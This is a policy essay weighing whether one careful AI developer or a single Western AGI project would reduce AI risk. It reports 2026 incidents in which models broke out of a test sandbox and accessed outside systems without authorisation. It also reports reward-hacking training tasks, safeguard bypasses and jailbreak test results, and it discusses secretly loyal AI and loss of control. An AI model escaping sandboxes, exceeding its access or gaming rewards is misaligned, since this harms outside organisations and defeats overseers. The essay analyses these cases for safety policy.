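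In May 2026 Anthropic applied the argument to countries. It wrote in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers by 2028 if they acted soon, and that democracies would then set the rules for the technology. Anthropic also expected a large lead to make safety easier, because companies in a close race hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate them. It asked Washington to stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. Rival American companies could all share such a lead, but in the future Anthropic hopes for, only a few developers remain at the frontier, and it would presumably be one of them.

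OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is the closest a major developer has come to endorsing a single protective leader, though under the charter that leader could be another organization.

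By July 2026 the heads of three leading companies had each proposed a regulator, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews, which could later become mandatory. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to the best models as leverage.

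In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for outsiders to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism. He also worried that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", which is an argument against trusting any single leader, including his own company.

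Altman has said that governments, not any one company, should make decisions about slowing AI development. OpenAI has also discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake in itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026). The idea included asking other leading AI companies to give similar stakes. The public would share in the profits, but the government would have a financial reason to protect the companies it regulates, as the Pentagon has with the missile business it invested in.

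### Do the careful companies behave better?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

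Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Both companies were running the models without the safeguards they add to public versions, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic said those safeguards would have blocked the behavior. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

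These incidents don't show which company is safer. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment, but Anthropic's already had an open connection, so nobody knows whether they would have broken out of a sealed one. The incidents do show that developers who take safety seriously can cause the kind of harm they warn about. They also show a benefit of having more than one leader, since Anthropic looked for its incidents only after a competitor disclosed one, a prompt that a sole leader would not have had.

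Anthropic described the underlying problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, including ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic suspects that the faulty tasks taught its models to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, and so contributed to the incidents. The pressure that is supposed to make trailing companies careless evidently affected a leading company too.

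Anthropic's caution also slowed its product work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features for a time. To test its explanation, it trained a model on 80 faulty tasks and put it through simulated hacking exercises. That model attacked simulated outside systems, while the public models Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the explanation, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself and only in simulation.

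Outside assessments give the leading companies modest marks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each in its *AI Safety Index*, the highest grades among eight developers. None got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was accelerating. METR (2026) had examined internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but as with Groves's claims about uranium, the public has to trust people who have seen the secret evidence.

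The difference in safeguards between American and Chinese developers is much larger. Anthropic cites a test by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. This evidence supports the claim that some of the developers catching up take less care to prevent misuse, but it has little bearing on whether one American company should lead another.

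### What holding Mythos back achieved

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations instead of selling it to the public, so that those organizations could repair their systems first. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025.

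This is the best evidence that a lead can protect people. Defenders started work before attackers had a comparable tool, and Anthropic could give them that time only because nobody else was selling one. It could have earned more by releasing the model widely at once. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had built the model first, the Chinese government would have had the early access.

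A small group of unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's system on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Having a single supplier does not make a model easy to guard if that supplier works through contractors and dozens of customers.

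Anthropic's lead also did not stop rivals from building similar models. By the end of June, less than three months later, OpenAI had GPT-5.6, whose hacking abilities caused similar concern. A cybersecurity firm said that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, equaled Mythos. Kahn doubted this because the firm's evidence was about finding flaws, which several public models could already do. There was no sign that GLM-5.2 could turn flaws into complete attacks on its own, as Mythos could, but he thought some open model would probably be able to within months.

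DW reported that the American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI had no lead comparable to Anthropic's, yet the request protected the public about as much as Anthropic's own decision did. Inside the United States, then, a rule about releases can provide this protection without any company being dominant. The government cannot make the same request of a Chinese developer, so this objection weakens the case for one company's lead more than the case for a national lead.

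### How long a lead lasts

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that copying had helped cut that lead to four to six months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber abilities was shrinking between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, made a similar comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated the gap from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

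| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Meserole, mid-2026 | American and foreign models | 4–6 months, down from 12–18 |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Closed and open-weight models, cyber abilities | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best public closed model and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
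| Raschka, December 2026 | Best public closed model and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | About 6 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. They may also understate the lead, since developers keep their newest models private for a while. Even so, all are far below the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

A lead protects people only if the leader uses it, for example to test a model longer or limit its release. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos model with stronger safeguards for general use. A company with a three-month lead could delay a release that long once and have about four weeks of its lead left.

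Distillation shortens the lead further. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. The resulting models gain many of the original's abilities but don't reliably inherit its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed at the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 within two months of Fable's release. If Kratsios is right, Anthropic helped a rival catch up by selling access to Fable.

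A company could slow this copying by restricting its best model to trusted customers, but it would lose revenue that pays for the next model. The restriction would also achieve little if another American company sold a comparable model, because Chinese developers could copy that one instead. Several companies would have to agree to restrict their models, which could violate antitrust law.

Even without distillation, there are economic reasons to expect leads to be short. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training the world's best model is very expensive but that matching it about six months later is cheap. Each further gain in ability takes several times more computing power, while better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level. If that cost falls fourfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train in January will cost $500 million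 to match in July and $250 million the following January. Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue indefinitely, so they see little need for antitrust action against AI companies now. Their reasoning also undermines the protective monopoly argument, because a company that can't keep a monopoly can't use one to hold others back.

Anthropic expects the opposite if chip controls hold. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. METR's November assessment partly supports this view. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the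 research.

The gap between public models had not visibly widened by December 2026, but a month of lead may now matter more. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead used to. It still leaves only three months for testing a model or repairing software, though AI can speed up that work too, as it did for Firefox.

### The government judges the careful company

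If society tolerates one company's lead because the company is careful, somebody has to decide whether it is careful. In 2026 the American government twice acted on its own judgment of Anthropic. The company sued over one decision and publicly disputed the other.

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut them off for everyone. The order was the first in which the administration required an AI company to restrict one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

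The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also develops competing ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. The company added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

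If Anthropic's tests are right, the government suspended a product for an ability that Anthropic's competitors were already selling. Anthropic is not a neutral source, although it says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. Two days before the order, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic still wanted this afterwards, but under a statute with clear and transparent procedures. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the episode. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who agreed that Anthropic had invited controls but called the order a significant escalation in the politicization of AI.

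The order also weakened the national lead it was supposed to protect. European politicians took it as evidence that they could not rely on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned of becoming "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Kahn reports that American businesses also began considering open models as a fallback, and that the most capable of these were Chinese.

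The dispute with the Pentagon concerned Anthropic's own rules. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

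On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

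The Pentagon's worry is partly reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a supplier won't switch off a system during an operation. But an agency can address that through contract terms or by choosing another supplier. In June a presidential memorandum had already told security agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent any company from disabling AI that the military depends on. The designation also punishes a company's willingness to refuse profitable uses, the trait that the careful-company argument relies on. AT&T and Boeing won the Pentagon's support by being useful to it, and a company that wants similar support may have to give up some of its caution.

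### Open weights and the companies' interests

In July 2026 the argument moved to open-weight models. Developers cannot recall these models once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the positions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented wide access as protection against control by a few companies and governments. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but he did not support a ban on open models.

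The disagreement depends partly on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. The Firefox case shows that defenders can gain a great deal from a model that finds software flaws, if they get it in time. Amodei suspects that severe biological risks may be harder to manage, because the attacker has a strong advantage. A vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update, so open release could be acceptable for one ability and dangerous for another.

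Critics see commercial motives in the warnings. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. Established companies also have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with.

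Amodei replies that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. His proposed testing would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most small developers but cover Anthropic. The conflict of interest is therefore weaker for testing than for chip controls and action against distillation, which would mostly hurt Anthropic's competitors. The other side has interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train and run open models. A computing threshold could also miss a developer that reaches dangerous abilities with less computing power by distilling a rival's model.

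The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski makes a different objection that would apply even if every warning were sincere. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the mistake was to assume that "the decision was theirs to make".

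He proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons, with enough computing power and access to advanced models for independent scientists to find errors that the companies miss. He admits that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. Independent researchers could study a dangerous model inside a secure facility without publishing its weights, so creating the commons would not require settling the dispute over open release. Somebody would still have to decide who gets in, but a body that doesn't sell a competing product could make that decision.

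Some of the developers' staff doubt that one company's caution is enough. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace itself. A month later, a proposal for a joint slowdown raised the question of an antitrust waiver.

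## Proposals for a single Western AI project

The best AI developers are only months apart, so a careful company cannot count on staying ahead of careless ones. Some people therefore propose ending the competition among Western companies by moving their most advanced work into a single project run by the United States or a group of allies. These proposals usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A government could create the project by merging the companies' research or by closing every project except the leading one.

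Proposals for a single Western AI project differ mainly over who would own it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants to take it away from the companies' owners. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) covers how to design such a project. Altman's idea of 5 percent government stakes would leave the companies separate, so it is not a proposal for a single project.

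The idea also has opponents. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or government ownership in the name of safety and security. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which began work that hardly anybody else in the West was doing, a single AI project would replace several companies that already do the work.

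### Racing at home and abroad

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the likely effects of having one project with those of having several. Its first point is that a single project would remove the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety to get ahead of one another, although teams inside the project might still compete.

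Forethought thinks this gain may be small, because governments can regulate several companies and because competition also encourages some kinds of care. Rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. For example, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. But customers can rarely judge whether a developer will lose control of its next model, so competition probably gives companies the least incentive to guard against the most serious dangers.

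The argument about China depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down when AI is surpassing human abilities and safety work is most valuable, and still stay ahead. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the lead, so faster development now could mean less racing then.

Forethought lists several reasons why this might not work. China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it more efficiently. A single Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and might try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. The first reason has become more plausible since 2024, because China now has many competing AI companies, which Beijing could merge as it merged its train makers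 in 2015.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do outside a state's borders. A merger would therefore end the rivalry that American law can already regulate, while the rivalry with China would continue beyond its reach. The paper also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

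### Theft, access and power

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to spend on securing them, and closer help from the government. But it would be the obvious target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones. Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a vendor's system, and a national project would need many vendors.

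Forethought concludes that a single project's model would be harder to steal but also a more valuable target, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger. It expects merging to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which would have the means and the strongest motive to steal the model. On this view, the security gained by merging supports the unknown user form of the protective monopoly argument more than the national champion form. Governments could also require strong security from several companies, which would have a large financial reason to comply if they could not otherwise sell their models.

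Forethought's main worry is concentration of power. Without rivals, the project would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct. Companies that compete for customers sell better products sooner and more cheaply, so a project with no competitors would probably give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the government, because the White House cannot control each of five companies as tightly as it could control one.

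Forethought considers the overall effect of a merger very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. It says this guess could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to slow racing among companies, or if China could not keep up with a merged Western effort. It puts the chance of disaster from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers would put it, and it has not modeled the trade-off between that risk and the risk from concentrated power.

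Forethought also denies that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs may reduce the number of companies, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Forethought thinks how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### Each project as another chance of disaster

The best reply to Forethought is that every new AGI project is a gamble, so the world should have as few of them as possible. If one uncontrollable system could do irreparable harm, a safe system built elsewhere may not make up for it, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them.

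Suppose that each of three independent projects has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.95³, or 85.7 percent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 14.3 percent. With five projects it is 22.6 percent. A single project would be safer than the three as long as its own risk was below 14.3 percent, which is almost three times the risk of each project it replaced.

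The calculation assumes that the projects fail for unrelated reasons. In practice, AI companies use similar training methods and hire from one another, so a hidden flaw in a common method could affect all of them. Suppose that part of each project's 5 percent risk comes from such a flaw, which would ruin every project at once, and that the rest is independent:

| Part of the 5% risk that all projects share | Chance that at least one of three fails |
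|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| 2 points | 10.7% |
| 4 points | 7.0% |
| All 5 points | 5.0% |

If all of the risk is common to every project, merging them does not reduce it, because three companies with the same flaw are no more dangerous than one.

A single project would also have no rivals to expose its mistakes. If this raised its risk from 5 percent to 10, it would still be safer than three independent projects with a 5 percent risk each, but more dangerous than three projects that share 4 of their 5 percentage points of risk. Ending the race could also lower the risk. If commercial pressure accounts for 2 of each company's 5 points, a project without that pressure would have a risk of only 3 percent. The case for merging therefore depends on whether competition mainly makes developers careless or mainly exposes their mistakes, and the incidents of 2026 contain evidence of both.

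Each new system adds risk, so a single project that trains three, each with an independent 5 percent risk, faces the same 14.3 percent total risk as three companies that train one each. Merging lowers the risk if the project then builds fewer dangerous systems or checks each one before starting the next. A regulator that had to approve every training run could achieve much the same with several companies, and Forethought suggests such a rule. Some defenders of a single project would answer that regulation this strict is itself centralization, but it would still leave several companies with the expertise to contradict one another.

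More projects also mean more chances to work out how to control very capable AI. If three companies each have an independent 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.7 percent. The others benefit only if the successful company shares its method, which it might prefer to sell or keep secret. More attempts are most useful while systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, because everyone can learn from a failure. The case for fewer attempts is much stronger once a single failure could be irreversible.

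The same arithmetic applies to theft. If three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27.1 percent. A single project could face twice the risk of each company, 20 percent, and still be safer overall. But this comparison assumes the three models are equally valuable, and a thief who wants the best one may gain little from stealing the third-best.

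### Models of the race

In mathematical models of AI races, these risks depend on developers' choices instead of being assumed. Each developer decides how much safety to give up to be first, and the solution is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. This work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

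If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, then lowering its safety level s by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The expected loss is d/n, where n is the number of teams, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. A team with no rival would choose full safety because it gains nothing by taking a risk.

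Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to use this result would be to encourage teams to merge. But their formula also shows how a merger could fail to reduce the risk. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese company race, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the American companies merge, only two teams remain and the chance falls to zero. But if the merger also convinces each side that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the chance returns to 50 percent. Forethought's worry about provoking China concerns this second scenario.

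Surprisingly, more information about skill can also increase the risk in the model. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, there is no risk if nobody knows how skilled anyone is. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own skill and 42 percent if each also knows its rival's, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the pool among more companies moves resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that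 a company would suffer anyway if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

These results favor consolidation in some circumstances, but they also support other policies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that binding commitments to caution can help, because rivals respond by slowing down too. A government project that puts safety first and competes with private companies can also help, and unlike a merger, it would keep several developers in existence. Limiting computing power has mixed effects. When there are few companies, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the increase on safety.

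Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the companies can only race. If it is above 1, they cannot race forever. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last. Both companies would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

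Faster safety research makes restraint easier. At 90 percent of top speed the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its newest models can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, but their teams choose once and cannot respond, whereas these companies can punish a rival for speeding up. Real developers can also respond, so I expect the later result to describe them better.

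### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The most detailed of these models is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan. It follows competing labs through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using more ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them, and if none happens, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing the takeoff a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

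Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. With three labs, finishing a month sooner is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's expected value, with 0.25 points coming from earlier profits and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. A catastrophe would harm all three labs, but each counts only its own loss. A lab therefore slows down only if the month removes about 8.3 percent of danger, three times the 2.75 percent. Under a rule that binds every lab, the threshold is 0.25 percent, because no lab gains on another and the threshold includes every lab's loss.

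| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

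Each extra lab raises the threshold, because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from. Restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

In the model, sharing all findings works as well as the common rule. If every lab published every discovery immediately, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

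Putting a single lab into Gan's formula gives the same 0.25 percent threshold as the common rule. In the model, therefore, merging the labs, holding them all to one pace and making them share everything have the same effect. The result supports ending the contest between labs, and a merger is only one way to do that. A secret national project would also be close to the opposite of full sharing.

Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 69 months is therefore calculated, while the 18 months is assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller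 gain. The model also leaves out whatever customers would lose by waiting four years longer for better AI.

China is the largest omission for anyone applying the result to a Western project. If the second lab in the table were Chinese, merging every American lab would produce the two-lab race, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe rather than the 6 percent under the common rule. A takeoff of 69 months is also far longer than any measured lead. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. That would help, but they could still do their own research.

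None of these models rests on data about real AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes a little closer because it tested people. Participants responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players in a game risk much less than a company or a state does, but if the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a Western project that pulled far ahead could make China's developers more reckless.

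### If the single project becomes the worse actor

The race models assume that the winner wants to avoid a catastrophe and has no harmful aims. Armstrong and colleagues assign the winning team the full value of 1 for any safe victory, whatever it does afterward. But a project that controlled the only very capable AI in the West could use it against the public, and so become the kind of actor it was meant to protect the public from.

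Forethought describes how a single project could let a small group seize power in the United States and keep it permanently. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so a few people could keep them for themselves. Someone inside could also train the AI to be secretly loyal to a person or faction, and there would be few independent experts to discover it. The group might need less cooperation from soldiers and officials than earlier dictators did, because AI could do some of their work.

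Having several companies offers some protection, because each can expose the others and a government can't easily capture all of them. Anthropic, for example, refused to allow unlimited military use of Claude. Researchers in a merged project could resign if they objected to an order, but the West would have no rival lab to hire them or build a competing system. The protection is incomplete, because one company might pull far ahead once AI does most of its research. In that case, Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the trained parameters of models built with a tenth of the computing power.

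Whether a merger is worth the added risk of a seizure of power depends on how likely the projects are to lose control of AI. Suppose that the two outcomes would be equally bad. If three independent projects each have a 5 percent chance of losing control, merging them into one project with the same 5 percent risk lowers the total chance by about 9 points. The merger is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a seizure by less than that. If 4 of each project's 5 points of risk come from a common cause, merging lowers the chance of losing control by only about 2 points. Someone who thinks each independent project has a 50 percent chance of losing control would put the reduction at 37.5 points, and may reasonably accept a lot of concentrated power. At the lower risks that Forethought assumes, the case against a merger is stronger, particularly if the projects' risks have common causes.

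A careful design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests that the project do only the basic training and safety testing, and share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Lawmakers could also forbid the project from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying. But these limits would be policies that the officials with the most influence over the project could relax. Competition does not depend on officials in this way, because customers can switch to a rival if a company mistreats them. Forethought says it has seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

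Shared ownership among allies is a partial answer. If several governments had their own staff inside the project and held some of its computing power on their own territory, one leader would find it harder to take over in secret. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied on a similar idea when it proposed scattering atomic plants among many countries. But the United States has most of the leading companies and could probably build the project alone, and it would have to give its allies real power over it.

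## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver to slow AI development

AI companies could end the race between them by merging, or by staying separate and agreeing on a slower pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for an antitrust waiver (a law or official assurance that lets competitors cooperate in ways antitrust law would otherwise forbid) so that rival developers could discuss slowing down.

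In the earlier cases, a dominant firm or a pair of merging firms usually asked the government to tolerate their size. This time several competitors wanted relief, and none claimed to be the careful firm that should win. They argued that competition was pushing all of them to move dangerously fast. The consulting engineers made the same kind of argument about competitive bidding in 1978, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

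### From a staff petition to a public pledge

Anthropic had raised the idea by June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor. The company wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said that a company pausing alone would only change which developer was ahead. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, yet no developer paused.

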